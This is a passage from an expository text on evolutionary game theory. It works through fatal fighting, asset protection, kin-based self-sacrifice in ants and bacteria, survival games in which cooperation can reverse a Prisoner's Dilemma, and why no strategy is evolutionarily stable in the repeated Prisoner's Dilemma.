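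A Hawk produces F/2 more newborns than a Dove would against the same opponent. With newborn survival C, these add CF/2 to its growth rate. If a share h of the population are Hawks, a Hawk's extra risk of death is hk/2. The gain and the loss balance at

h = CF/k.

In the standard game, the share of Hawks was the value of the prize divided by the loss from injury. Here the prize, F, is multiplied by the share of newborns that survive, C, while the risk of death, k, stays the same. If F = 2, k = 0.5 and there is room for every newborn, CF/k is 4, so Hawks take over completely. If crowding lets only one newborn in ten survive, CF/k falls to 0.4 and Hawks settle at 40 per cent, even though F and k have not changed.

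However, fighting also affects crowding. Suppose each player has one contest per unit of time and dies of other causes at a rate of 0.04. The population holds steady when surviving births, CF/2 per head, equal deaths, h²k/2 + 0.04. With k = 0.5, this makes the balance point CF/k equal to h² + 0.16. Hawks therefore become more common when

h² + 0.16 > h,

which is true when h is below 20 per cent or above 80 per cent. A population that starts below 80 per cent settles at 20 per cent Hawks, while one that starts above it becomes all Hawks. In the peaceful population 5 per cent of newborns survive, compared with 29 per cent in the violent one, where deaths in fights keep freeing nest sites. Better newborn survival makes each contest more worth the risk, so the violence sustains itself. Argasinski and Broom find a second, all-Hawk stable state in their own version of the game too.

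The calculation assumes that population size adjusts immediately to the mix of strategies. Argasinski and Broom's simulations show that this assumption can be badly wrong when the population is small, because its size then lags behind the steady size while the mix is still changing.

Maturation time also changes this trade-off, because a parent risks death now but its young join the breeding population later. The 2026 preprint, marked as work in progress, models today's new adults as the offspring of an earlier population. If the population has since doubled, half as many parents produced them, so a birth counts for half as much against a death today. The delay therefore makes survival more valuable in a growing population and less valuable in a shrinking one. Argasinski and colleagues conclude that no constant number can then represent a strategy's fitness.

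### Fatal fights and protecting what one has

The value of an individual's life also changes as it ages or gains resources. Biologists measure it by residual reproductive value, the number of offspring an individual can still expect to have. *Escape behavior* (Cooper and Blumstein, 2015) notes that this value falls to zero when a predator kills the animal. An animal that can expect few more offspring has little to lose by taking risks.

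Enquist and Leimar (1990), in *The evolution of fatal fighting*, modelled contests that end when one side gives up or dies. In a simple version, two unrelated, evenly matched animals fight over a prize worth V offspring, and each expects V₀ more offspring if it survives. An animal that withdraws keeps V₀, while one that fights to the death has an even chance of getting V + V₀ or nothing, so it expects (V + V₀)/2. Fighting is therefore better whenever the prize is worth more than the animal's future (V > V₀). With a prize of 10 and a future worth 2, fighting yields an expected 6 offspring and withdrawing yields 2. If the future is worth 30, fighting yields 20 and withdrawing 30.

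Cronin and Monnin (2010), in *Self-sacrifice in 'desperado' contests between relatives*, give Enquist and Leimar's general condition for fatal fighting as V₀/V < 1 − r, where r is the relatedness of the contestants. Kinship makes fatal fighting less likely, but relatives may still fight to the death when the future is worth little enough. In these circumstances, male fig wasps fight over mates and honeybee queens fight over a colony.

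The value of a contested prize, and of an animal's future, can depend on how other animals behave. Grafen points out in *Divisive asymmetries* that winning a territory is worth more where animals respect ownership, because the winner is likely to keep it for a long time, than where territories change hands often and the winner may soon lose it. Losing a fight also reduces an animal's expected future reproduction, by an amount that can depend on how the population settles fights.

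Animals that have more to lose should be more careful. The mathematical biologist Colin Clark called this the asset-protection principle. Suppose a young fish has a future worth A offspring. A feeding trip would add g, but carries a probability m that a predator kills it. The trip is worth making if

(1 − m)(A + g) > A,

or if m is less than g/(A + g). When the trip adds 2, a fish whose future is worth 2 should accept any risk below one half. A fish whose future is worth 18 should accept only a risk below one tenth.

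The second part of Clark's principle is that animals should generally accept more risk later in the feeding season (Reinhardt 2002, *Asset protection in juvenile salmon*). A fish that dies early loses both its present assets and everything it would have gained on later trips. If its present assets are worth 2 and it expects to add 6 more, its life is worth 8, and it should accept a risk of at most one fifth for a gain of 2. On the last day, when no later trips remain, a fish with the same assets should accept a risk of up to one half for the same gain. A growing fish is subject to both parts of the principle, since its assets increase as the season runs out.

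### Self-sacrifice for relatives

Residual reproductive value counts only an individual's own offspring, but its death can also help relatives that carry the same strategy. Hamilton's rule gives the condition for this. Suppose that players meet in pairs, and that carriers of a rule of play give their partner b extra offspring at a cost of c of their own. Carriers make up a share p of the population. Because relatives tend to meet, a carrier's partner is also a carrier with probability r + (1 − r)p, while a non-carrier's partner is a carrier with probability (1 − r)p. The gains from these meetings are

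carrier: b[r + (1 − r)p] − c

non-carrier: b(1 − r)p.

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves rb − c, so the helping rule spreads when

rb > c.

If helping kills the helper, c is its whole residual reproductive value. In most animals, r between full siblings is one half, so the sibling must gain more than twice what the helper loses. If an old animal would have only 0.2 more offspring on average, selection can favor its dying for a sibling that gains just over 0.4. A young animal that would have 3 more needs a gain of more than 6. These gains must be net of crowding, because a rescued sibling that takes a nest site from another sibling adds nothing to the family's total.

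Cronin and Monnin applied this reasoning to the ant *Aphaenogaster senilis*, whose colonies have one queen. When she dies, the workers rear a few replacements, all full sisters with a relatedness of 0.75. The first-born usually inherits the colony and the others die. Enquist and Leimar's condition predicts that a younger queen will fight, because she has almost no chance of breeding elsewhere, but she usually gives way.

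Cronin and Monnin's explanation is that a fight can kill both queens. Let d now be the probability of this, and let the colony be worth V to the queen that gets it. A younger queen who gives way dies, but her sister's success is worth rV to her. If she fights an equally strong sister, she expects

(1 − d)(V/2 + rV/2).

Giving way is better when d is greater than (1 − r)/(1 + r). For unrelated queens this threshold is 1, so they should always fight. For full sisters it is 1/7, so a 15 per cent chance of both dying is enough to make giving way the better choice. For clones it is zero, so any chance of both dying is enough.

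One experiment fits the model less well. Researchers removed one mandible from the first-born queen so that she could not bite effectively, but the younger queen still did not fight and usually died. Against a rival with no chance of winning, the threshold rises to one quarter, and the fight would be much less likely to kill both queens. Cronin and Monnin suggest that selection may never have favoured queens who assess their rivals, because sisters seldom differ enough for this to matter. They also leave open whether the workers or the older queen manipulate the younger one. The experiment confirms that queens give up their lives without a fight, but it does not show that relatedness is the reason.

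### Bacteria that burst to release toxins

Self-sacrifice is easiest to explain among clones, where r = 1 and Hamilton's rule reduces to b > c. Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* make toxins called colicins, which kill competing bacteria. In many of these strains, a cell releases the toxin by bursting, which kills the cell. Its clone-mates carry a gene that protects them from the toxin, so they survive and can use the space and nutrients the dead competitors leave.

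If a cell's own expected contribution to the later population counts as 1, selection favors bursting when it makes room for more than one additional member of the clone. Unlike the desperate fighter, the dying cell doesn't need to have poor prospects, because each clone-mate counts exactly as much toward the lineage as the cell itself.

Usually only a small fraction of cells burst, even though the others carry the same genes. The inherited rule is therefore closer to "burst with a low probability, and more often under stress" than to "always burst", which would leave no survivors to benefit. Some cells that follow the rule regularly die, but it persists because their deaths benefit survivors that carry the same genes.

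A mutant that keeps the protective gene but never bursts can spread, because it gets the extra room without dying. Whether it does depends on which cells live nearby. Suppose each burst makes room for five more protected cells, so b = 5 and c = 1. Bursting then spreads only if r is above one fifth. When each colony grows from a single cell, r is close to 1, and a colony of mutants that never burst gets no toxin. In well-stirred liquid, bursting and non-bursting strains benefit alike, so r can fall below one fifth and the cells that preserve themselves replace those that burst.

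## Repeated games in which the payoff is survival

Survival games are repeated games in which the payoff is the probability of being alive at the end, without counting offspring. They model situations in which two animals face a series of cold nights or predator attacks and may depend on each other. An animal can shorten its own life by protecting itself at its partner's expense, because it may soon have to face the danger alone.

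In the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player can affect how long the game lasts. In *Cooperation in a repeated game with random payment function*, Eshel and Weinshall (1988) let the result of each encounter affect whether a player can take part in the next. Payoffs in their model are chances of survival, which vary at random between encounters, and the players decide each time whether to cooperate. They proved, under fairly mild assumptions, that every Nash equilibrium of the whole game includes cooperation in some encounters that would be Prisoner's Dilemmas if played in isolation.

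Wakeley and Nowak studied a simpler version that they could solve exactly, in which the odds stay the same, the number of dangers is fixed at n, and each player either always cooperates or always defects. They were inspired by Peter Kropotkin, who argued in 1902 that animals in northern Eurasia survived harsh winters through mutual aid. They point out that Kropotkin never considered whether an animal might do better by taking advantage of its companions.

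### How the game works

In each step, a cooperator survives with probability a if its partner cooperates and b if its partner defects. A defector survives with probability c if its partner cooperates and d if its partner defects. If one player dies, the other faces the remaining steps alone and survives each with the loner survival probability, written ℓ here.

Take a = 0.8, b = 0.6, c = 0.9, d = 0.7 and ℓ = 0.3. Whatever its partner does, a player with a partner raises its own chance of surviving the step by 10 percentage points if it defects. A single step is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, and defecting is self-preserving behaviour within that step. But defecting also lowers the partner's chance of survival by 20 points. The two players live or die independently, so multiplying their chances gives the possible results of one step:

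| Pair | Both survive | Only one survives | Neither survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | a² = 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Cooperator and defector | bc = 0.54 | 0.06 (cooperator), 0.36 (defector) | 0.04 |
| Two defectors | d² = 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

The game is a Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next step depend only on who is alive now. It has six states: the three kinds of pair, a lone cooperator, a lone defector, and both players dead. A pair can lose members but never regain them.

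To survive n steps, a player must first survive one. If its partner also survives, the player has n − 1 steps left in company. Otherwise it has n − 1 steps left alone, which it survives with probability ℓ^(n−1). Writing a(n) for the chance that a cooperator with a cooperating partner survives n steps, and likewise for the other three cases, this gives

a(n) = a [ a · a(n−1) + (1 − a) ℓ^(n−1) ]

b(n) = b [ c · b(n−1) + (1 − c) ℓ^(n−1) ]

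c(n) = c [ b · c(n−1) + (1 − b) ℓ^(n−1) ]

d(n) = d [ d · d(n−1) + (1 − d) ℓ^(n−1) ].

All four equal 1 when n = 0. A cooperator with a cooperating partner survives two steps with probability 0.8 × (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.56. A defector with a cooperating partner survives two steps with probability 0.9 × (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.594.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma that reverses

Repeating the calculation gives these chances of surviving the whole game, in per cent:

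| Steps | Cooperator with cooperator | Defector with cooperator | Cooperator with defector | Defector with defector | Class of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 70.0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 2 | 56.0 | 59.4 | 34.2 | 40.6 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 19.0 | 21.8 | Stag Hunt |
| 4 | 24.3 | 20.0 | 10.4 | 11.2 | Stag Hunt |
| 5 | 15.7 | 11.1 | 5.679 | 5.678 | Harmony Game |

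When the game lasts three or more steps (n ≥ 3), a player with a cooperating partner is more likely to survive if it also cooperates. With a defecting partner, defection remains slightly better until n = 5. Cooperators must make up about 59 per cent of the population to spread at n = 3, but only 16 per cent at n = 4. At n = 5, cooperation spreads from any starting share. Its advantage with a defecting partner is tiny at n = 5, but at n = 6 a player with such a partner has a 3.1 per cent chance of surviving if it cooperates and a 2.8 per cent chance if it defects.

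The reversal happens because defectors lose their partners sooner. After one step with a cooperating partner, 90 in 100 defectors are alive, but 36 of them are alone. Among cooperators, 80 in 100 are alive and 16 of them are alone. A loner has a 30 per cent chance of surviving the next step, so more cooperators than defectors are soon left alive.

Protecting oneself at every step can therefore lower one's chance of surviving the whole game. A cooperator is more likely to survive because it keeps its partner alive, so its help is not a sacrifice in the long run. This doesn't require kinship, memory or retaliation. An unconditional cooperator is easily exploited in the ordinary repeated game, but in the survival game a defector that exploits its partner tends to lose that partner.

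### When cooperation wins in a long game

The recursion has an exact solution. For two cooperators it is

a(n) = [ (a − ℓ) a^(2n) − a(1 − a) ℓ^n ] / (a² − ℓ),

and the other three have the same form, with bc or d² in place of a². Each chance of survival is thus made up of one term that shrinks at the rate at which pairs stay intact and another that shrinks at the rate at which loners survive. In a long enough game, the term that shrinks most slowly determines the result.

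Wakeley and Nowak's general condition for cooperation to win is that a² is larger than both bc and the loner survival probability, ℓ. This means two cooperators must be more likely to both survive a step than a mixed pair is, and more likely than a loner is to survive it alone. By definition a is larger than d, so a² is always larger than d². In the example, a² is 0.64, while bc is 0.54, d² is 0.49 and ℓ is 0.3. If cooperators and defectors have different chances of surviving alone, a² must exceed both.

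Two kinds of long game can satisfy this condition. If mixed pairs last longer than pairs of defectors, and both last longer than loners, the game becomes a Harmony Game, as in the example. If pairs of defectors last longer than mixed pairs, it becomes or stays a Stag Hunt. A lone cooperator among defectors is then still at a disadvantage, but the share of cooperators needed for cooperation to spread falls towards zero as the game gets longer.

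Most Prisoner's Dilemmas meet the part of the condition that concerns pairs, a² > bc. Wakeley and Nowak calculated that 90 per cent of them do if every combination of survival chances counts equally. All of them do under the usual extra requirement that a, the survival chance under mutual cooperation, exceeds the average of b and c. These figures leave out loner survival.

Dividing Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 by 100 and adding each to a baseline survival chance of 0.94 produces a survival game. With a loner survival probability of 0.9, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for up to 14 steps and a Hawk-Dove game from 15 to 37. From 38 steps on, cooperation wins from any starting mixture of strategies. In a 38-step game, two cooperators each have about a 16 per cent chance of surviving to the end.

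The change to cooperation comes at fewer steps when the dangers are greater. Halving every chance of death in the first example gives a = 0.9, b = 0.8, c = 0.95, d = 0.85 and ℓ = 0.65. Cooperating with a cooperating partner then becomes the better choice at 6 steps instead of 3, and cooperation takes over from any starting mixture at 11 steps instead of 5. In this milder game, the disadvantage of cooperating grows slightly between the first step and the second.

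The game length the theorem requires can be too long to matter in practice. In one of Wakeley and Nowak's Hawk-Dove examples, a² is 0.9409 and bc is 0.9405, so the condition barely holds. Cooperation wins from any mixture only at 615 steps, when a given player's chance of being alive is about one in 10^16. The theorem is correct for this game, but no real population could survive long enough for it to apply.

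If a cooperator and a defector make the most durable pair, so that bc is the largest rate, a long game is a Hawk-Dove game with a stable mixture of the two types. Some self-protection at the partner's expense therefore survives. When loners have almost no chance of surviving, the share of cooperators settles at b/(b + c).

### When loners survive well

The result can reverse when a player is safer alone. In one of Wakeley and Nowak's examples, a = 0.8, b = 0.5, c = 0.7 and d = 0.4, and the loner survival probability is 0.9. In a single step, cooperating raises a player's own chance of survival by 10 points whatever the partner does, so the game starts as a Harmony Game. It becomes a Stag Hunt at three steps and a Prisoner's Dilemma at nine. At nine steps, a player with a cooperating partner has a 24.7 per cent chance of surviving if it defects and a 24.5 per cent chance if it cooperates.

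Defecting in this game puts the defector at greater risk while its partner is alive. But it also puts the partner at greater risk, and if the partner dies, the defector's chance of surviving each step rises from at most 0.8 to 0.9. In very long games, a defector is about 3 per cent more likely to survive than a cooperator if the partner cooperates, and about 19 per cent more likely if the partner defects.

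The example also shows that long games don't necessarily favour cooperation. Cooperating is the self-preserving choice at each step of this game, but it lowers a player's chance of surviving to the end. In both examples, a player that considers only the present danger ignores whether it would be better off with a partner or without one.

In a long game, whichever of cooperators or defectors survives better alone wins, provided its chance of surviving alone is higher than any pair's chance of keeping both members alive. How partners treat each other then has little effect on the outcome, because almost everyone who survives to the end has spent most of the game alone.

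### Defecting near the end

Players who always cooperate or always defect can't exploit the last step, when a partner's survival no longer matters. In the five-step example, a player whose partner always cooperates has a 15.7 per cent chance of survival if it also always cooperates, and a 17.4 per cent chance if it defects only in the last step. So even when always cooperating beats always defecting, it can fail to be evolutionarily stable.

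In an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of known length, backward induction leads both players to defect in every round. Both defect in the last round, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *The consequences of switching strategies in a two-player iterated survival game* (Salagnac and Wakeley, 2021) showed that this argument can fail when the payoff is survival.

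To see why, suppose both players are alive and the partner cooperates in the present step. Let V be the player's chance of surviving the remaining steps if both players get through this one, and L its chance if it has to go on alone. Cooperating now gives a total chance of a²V + a(1 − a)L, and defecting gives bcV + c(1 − b)L. Defecting is better when

(c − a) L > (a² − bc)(V − L).

The left-hand side is the player's gain in safety from defecting, multiplied by its chance of surviving the rest of the game alone. The right-hand side is the drop in the chance that both players survive, multiplied by how much a living partner adds to the player's chance of surviving the rest of the game. In the running example, c − a and a² − bc are both 0.1, so a player should cooperate whenever having a partner more than doubles its chance of surviving the rest of the game.

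Let V and L be a player's chances of surviving the remaining steps with and without a partner. No steps remain after the last one, so V and L are both 1 and the player defects in the last step. One step earlier, it knows that both players will defect in the last step, which gives V = 0.7 and L = 0.3. Having a partner more than doubles its chance of surviving the last step, so it cooperates, and the backward induction stops there.

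Salagnac and Wakeley analysed strategies that cooperate until a fixed number of steps remain and then defect. In a single-step Prisoner's Dilemma, three cutoffs for the loner survival probability determine which of these strategies are stable. The last column gives each cutoff's value in the running example.

| Cutoff | What follows if loner survival is below it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between a² and a | Against a partner who always cooperates, only a limited number of final defections pays | 0.72 |
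| Between d² and d | Once both players defect for long enough at the end, starting one step earlier no longer pays | 0.595 |
| Between d² and d, if bc is larger than d² | Once both players defect for long enough at the end, cooperating for one more step pays | 0.56 |

Each cutoff is a weighted average of the two numbers it lies between. The cutoff in the top row, for instance, is

[ (c − a) a² + (a² − bc) a ] / [ (c − a) + (a² − bc) ].

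A large gain in the player's own safety moves the cutoff down towards a², so defection is advantageous even when loners do fairly badly. A large loss in the chance that both survive moves it up towards a. The middle row uses the same weights, with d² and d in place of a² and a. The bottom row compares the safety a player gives up by cooperating with a defector, d − b, with the improvement in the pair's chances, bc − d².

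Loner survival in the example is 0.3, which is below all three cutoffs. Defecting in only the last step and defecting in only the last two are therefore both evolutionarily stable against other strategies of this kind, however long the game is. Defecting in the last three steps is not stable, because a player whose partner defects in all three has a 22.5 per cent chance of surviving them if it cooperates in the first and defects in the other two, but a 21.8 per cent chance if it defects in all three.

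In gentler games the range of stable strategies can be wide. Salagnac and Wakeley give a 20-step case with a = 0.97, b = 0.93, c = 0.98, d = 0.95 and ℓ = 0.86, in which every strategy with between 4 and 15 final defections is stable. Two players who each defect in the last 4 steps have about a 36 per cent chance of surviving, while two who defect in the last 15 have about a 26 per cent chance. If both players start by defecting throughout, each one's best reply is to defect in the last 15 steps, and they stay there because neither can improve its chances by changing alone.

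Raising b and c by 0.01 each leaves this game with no stable strategy. If both players keep switching to the best reply to their previous strategy, they end up alternating between defecting in the last 4 rounds and defecting in the last 11. Against a partner who cooperates for most of the game, it is better to start defecting earlier, but once both players do this, the risk of being left alone makes it better to cooperate for longer.

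To find out how common these outcomes are, Salagnac and Wakeley drew a million sets of survival chances at random and kept those that met the conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma. When the chances could take any value, defecting one step earlier was always advantageous in about 67 per cent of the games. When players with partners had at least a 90 per cent chance of surviving each step, and loners at least a 70 per cent chance, this was true of 23 per cent. These are percentages of randomly drawn games, and nobody knows how often real animals face each kind.

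The final defections also depend on the players knowing when the game will end. Suppose the running example continues after each step with probability δ, so the players never know which step is the last. The same inequality then applies at every step. If the partner always cooperates, having a living partner more than doubles a player's chances when δ is above about 0.88, so any defection lowers the defector's own chance of being alive at the end.

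### Surviving to keep earning

Survival can also matter because a living player continues to collect payoffs. *High Cost of Survival Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* (Smirnov, 2025) models a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which players must cover a survival cost after every round, and those with higher payoffs are more likely to live. If one player dies, the other keeps what it has earned but gets nothing more from the partnership. A partner's death therefore harms a defector by removing a source of payoffs, whereas in Wakeley and Nowak's game it may leave the defector to face danger alone.

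Let R be the payoff to each of two cooperators in a round, and T the payoff to a defector who exploits a cooperator. If x is the expected number of rounds that two cooperators play together, and z the expected number that a defector and a cooperator do, unconditional cooperation resists unconditional defection when Rx > Tz, or

x / z > T / R.

With Axelrod's payoffs, T/R is 5/3. Suppose each of two cooperators survives a round with probability 0.95, an exploiting defector always survives, and there is no limit on the number of rounds. Two cooperators then play together for an average of 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about 10.3 rounds. If an exploited cooperator survives each round with probability 0.3, exploitation lasts about 1.4 rounds on average. The ratio x/z is then 7.2, which is above 5/3, so cooperation is stable. If that probability is 0.9, exploitation lasts 10 rounds on average, the ratio falls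 to 1.03, and defectors invade. Cooperation stops being stable when the exploited cooperator's probability of surviving a round reaches about 0.84.

Here, self-preservation makes the cooperative strategy less stable, which reverses the usual connection. A cooperator that survives exploitation gives the defector more rounds to exploit it. The strategy resists invasion better if exploited cooperators die quickly, because their deaths end the defector's gains.

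Smirnov also ran a simulation in which cooperators initially made up 30 per cent of 1,000 agents. The payoffs were 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each pair played up to four rounds. Defectors took over when agents had to give up 1 point a round to survive, but cooperators took over when they had to give up 2.

At the higher cost, the formula's payoffs would have favoured the defectors. Over four rounds, two cooperators earn 12 and two defectors earn 8. In a mixed pair, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator earns 1 before the cooperator dies. Cooperators would therefore need more than 47 per cent of the population to spread. But the simulation subtracts the survival cost from what agents have earned and lets only survivors reproduce. It shows that costly survival can help a minority of cooperators, though under harsher rules than the formula's.

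In *Survivor's dilemma*, Kayser and Lampert (2021) measure fitness by expected lifespan, since an animal that lives longer has more time to breed. Their model allows any number of players, and the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma are again chances of survival. They describe the defector's loss of its partner as an indirect punishment for free-riding, although no player intends to punish the defector.

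Cooperation is harder to establish in the running example when the payoff is lifespan rather than survival to the end of five steps, because lifespan also counts the early steps, when defectors are still ahead. If the dangers continue until both players are dead, a player with a cooperating partner survives 2.41 steps on average if it cooperates and 2.29 if it defects. With a defecting partner, it survives 1.36 steps if it cooperates and 1.55 if it defects. The game is then a Stag Hunt in which cooperators spread only if they already make up more than about 61 per cent of the population, whereas under the five-step payoff they could spread from any share.

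Kayser and Lampert found that, with two players, cooperation needs a smaller starting share when its benefits are larger relative to its costs and when the environment is less volatile. With three players, cooperators can also invade a population of only defectors under some conditions.

The effect of a harsh environment on cooperation therefore depends on which conditions are harsh. Danger favours cooperation when it makes living alone much worse than living with a partner, but it can also end partnerships before the partners benefit. *Binary birth-death dynamics and the expansion of cooperation* describes a spatial version of this limit.

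In this 2014 model, players occupy sites on a network, and any player whose payoff falls below a survival threshold dies and leaves its site empty. Cooperation does best at intermediate thresholds. If the threshold is so high that even a defector surrounded by cooperators can't reach it, the population dies out.

### Extra offspring, new partners and shared dangers

In Wakeley and Nowak's game, surviving cooperators and defectors have the same number of offspring. In the five-step example, a lone defector among cooperators has an 11.1 per cent chance of surviving, compared with 15.7 per cent for the cooperators. If surviving defectors had about 41 per cent more offspring than surviving cooperators, this would offset their lower chance of survival, and any larger advantage would let them invade. Defectors could easily have such an advantage if defecting means taking more of the food as well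 as more of the shelter.

Cooperation must also have a chance to benefit other cooperators. In a population of two, a lone cooperator can only meet a defector. Wakeley and Nowak show that if both types survive equally well alone and the defector is more likely to survive when the two are paired, the cooperator stays at a disadvantage however long the game is. Their main conclusions still hold in moderately large populations.

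The threat of being left alone disappears if a lost partner is easy to replace. If a survivor could find another cooperator at once, its prospects would be unchanged by the loss, so L would equal V. The right-hand side of the inequality would then be zero, and defecting would be advantageous at every step. Salagnac and Wakeley recognise that changing partners conflicts with the basic idea of their model. They also note that where loners survive well, a player might do better to leave its partner than to defect and wait for the partner to die.

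Real dangers often strike both partners at once, but in the model they live or die independently. Wakeley and Nowak report that Eshel and Shaked had allowed for linked deaths in a similar game in 2001. Linked deaths change only the chance that both players survive a step. Suppose that in the running example every danger that kills the safer player in a pair also kills the other. Two cooperators then both survive with probability 0.8 instead of 0.64, and a mixed pair with probability 0.6 instead of 0.54. Defecting now lowers the chance that both survive by 0.2 instead of 0.1, so cooperation is the better choice once having a partner improves a player's prospects by half, where before it had to double them. But if a mixed pair were as likely to survive together as two cooperators, defecting would not reduce the chance of keeping a partner and would always be the better choice.

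Evolutionary stability depends most on the assumption that behaviour is fixed. Salagnac and Wakeley's players decide before the game when to start defecting, and they don't react to their partner's moves. If players can react, a mutant could follow the residents' plan but retaliate if its partner defected early. Residents never defect early, so the mutant would tie with them, as always-cooperate does with Tit for Tat. A strategy that was evolutionarily stable would therefore become at best neutrally stable.

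## Why no rule of play is safe from every invader in an ordinary repeated game

In a population where everyone plays Tit for Tat, nobody ever retaliates, so the strategy can lose its instruction to retaliate by drift. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that this weakness affects every pure strategy, meaning one that never randomises. They concluded that it casts doubt on several of Axelrod's claims about the evolution of reciprocity.

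According to Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, the theorem holds when the continuation probability δ exceeds the smaller of two ratios. With Axelrod's payoffs, these are (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2 and (1 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1/3, so the theorem covers every game with δ above 1/3.

### Rules that differ only in unused instructions

Boyd and Lorberbaum's argument is easiest to follow with two relatives of TFT. Tit for Two Tats (TF2T) defects only after its partner has defected twice in a row. Suspicious Tit for Tat (STFT) defects in the first round and then copies its partner's last move, as TFT does. The expected totals at δ = 0.9 are:

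| Total earned at δ = 0.9 | against TFT | against TF2T | against STFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| by TFT | 30 | 30 | 23.7 |
| by TF2T | 30 | 30 | 27 |
| by STFT | 26.3 | 32 | 10 |

TFT and TF2T tie when they play themselves or each other, because neither ever defects first. Their scores differ against STFT, which defects in the first round. TFT retaliates, and the two then take turns defecting, so TFT gets 0, 5, 0, 5 and so on, for a total of 4.5/(1 − 0.81), or about 23.7. TF2T overlooks the first defection, STFT copies its cooperation, and both cooperate from the second round on. TF2T therefore gets 0 + 0.9 × 30 = 27.

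As long as a few STFT players are present, TFT loses ground to TF2T. STFT can't maintain itself in a TFT population, where it earns 26.3 points to the residents' 30, but new mutations can keep supplying it. If STFT makes up 1 per cent of the population, TF2T earns about 0.03 points more per game than TFT. This tiny advantage lets TF2T spread by selection rather than relying on chance.

TF2T is not safe either, because STFT earns 32 against it. Once TF2T has replaced about 65 per cent of the TFT players, a rare STFT player earns more than 30 and can spread without new mutations. If only TF2T and STFT then remain, the population settles at 17/19 TF2T and 2/19 STFT.

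The same approach works against any pure strategy. If the resident strategy isn't a best reply to itself, some mutant simply earns more. If it is, imagine a "twin" and a "tester" at δ = 0.9:

1. The tester opens with the move that residents never open with, and defects in the second round.
2. The twin behaves like a resident unless its partner opens with the unexpected move. In that case it does the opposite of what a resident would do in the second round, and defects from then on.
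3. From the third round on, the tester cooperates if its partner reacted as the twin does, and defects if its partner reacted as a resident does.

Residents and twins always tie with each other because neither opens with the unexpected move. But against a tester, a resident can expect at most 10 points from the second round on, while a twin can expect at least 0 + 9 × 5 = 45. Twins therefore gain on residents whenever testers are present.

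This failure is more serious than failing the strict ESS definition, which a strategy does if it ties with any twin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, Boyd and Lorberbaum's condition allows ties, provided that the tied strategy never does better than the resident against any third strategy. The tester shows that even this condition fails.

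Mixtures of several rules and rules that randomise can also be invaded. Farrell and Ware extended the theorem to finite mixtures of pure strategies in *Evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, and Brembs reports that Lorberbaum extended it in 1994 to strategies that randomise. These proofs show only that a dangerous pair of mutants exists, and the two may not appear in a real population, or may not appear together.

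### Indirect invasion

Invaders can arrive one after another. In an indirect invasion, a strategy that earns the same payoff as the resident first spreads by chance, which then allows another strategy to invade. For example, always-cooperate (ALLC) can drift into a tit-for-tat (TFT) population and allow always-defect (ALLD) to invade.

Some neutrally stable strategies are more vulnerable to this than others, so *Robustness against indirect invasions* (van Veelen, 2012) proposed a test for it. A strategy passes if no chain of tied strategies, each able to drift in after the one before, leads to a strategy that does better than the last in the chain.

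A strategy that passes can still lose its majority to a tied strategy. However, an earlier version of the paper, *But some neutrally stable strategies are more neutrally stable than others*, proves that the strategy and its direct and indirect neutral mutants form an asymptotically stable set under the replicator equation. A population that starts close enough to the set converges to it, although the mix of strategies within it can change.

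No strategy in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma passes this test when δ is large enough. In *In and out of equilibrium I*, García and van Veelen (2016) proved that, for any strategy, a mutant that earns the same payoff can spread by drift and give a second mutant an advantage. Their result covers repeated games in which individual and collective interests conflict in each round.

Defection is vulnerable in the same way as cooperation. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, give an example that starts with a population of ALLD players. STFT can drift in because it defects first and keeps defecting when its partners do, so both strategies earn 10 at δ = 0.9. The next invader, Cooperate-Tit-for-Tat (CTFT), cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner's last move.

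CTFT loses a point in each of the first two rounds against ALLD and earns 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 in total, so it can't invade ALLD directly. But STFT responds to its cooperation, which gives CTFT 0.9 × 30 = 27. If STFT makes up a share m of the population, a rare CTFT player earns

27m + 8.1(1 − m),

which is more than the residents' 10 once m exceeds about 10 per cent. By comparison, ALLC must reach 4/9 of a TFT population before ALLD can invade. In these two examples, chance has to change the population much less to make cooperation possible than to make it collapse.

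### Whether populations find these paths

García and van Veelen used simulations to check whether ordinary mutation produces these paths. They represented each strategy as a finite-state automaton, a machine with internal states. Each state specifies a move and which state follows each possible move by the partner. ALLD needs one state and TFT needs two.

The 2018 paper describes simulations with populations of 512 and 1,024 players. Every player starts with ALLD, and random pairs play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.75. Each member of the next generation copies a player chosen with probability proportional to its payoff. With probability 1 in 10,000, the new player's automaton mutates by gaining or losing a state, changing a move, or changing which state follows another. The number of states is unlimited, and a series of these mutations can turn any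 automaton into any other.

García and van Veelen also needed to know whether the strategies that became common were Nash equilibria. They could not test each one against infinitely many rivals, but they could calculate the best possible reply to an automaton, because it has only finitely many states. For TFT at δ = 0.9 with Axelrod's payoffs, let V₁ be the most an opponent can expect when TFT is about to cooperate, and V₂ the most it can expect when TFT is about to defect. In each state the opponent chooses the better of cooperating and defecting:

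V₁ = max(3 + 0.9V₁, 5 + 0.9V₂)

V₂ = max(0 + 0.9V₁, 1 + 0.9V₂).

The solution is V₁ = 30 and V₂ = 27. TFT starts by cooperating, so no opponent can expect more than 30 against it. TFT earns 30 against itself, so it is a Nash equilibrium even when every possible strategy is allowed.

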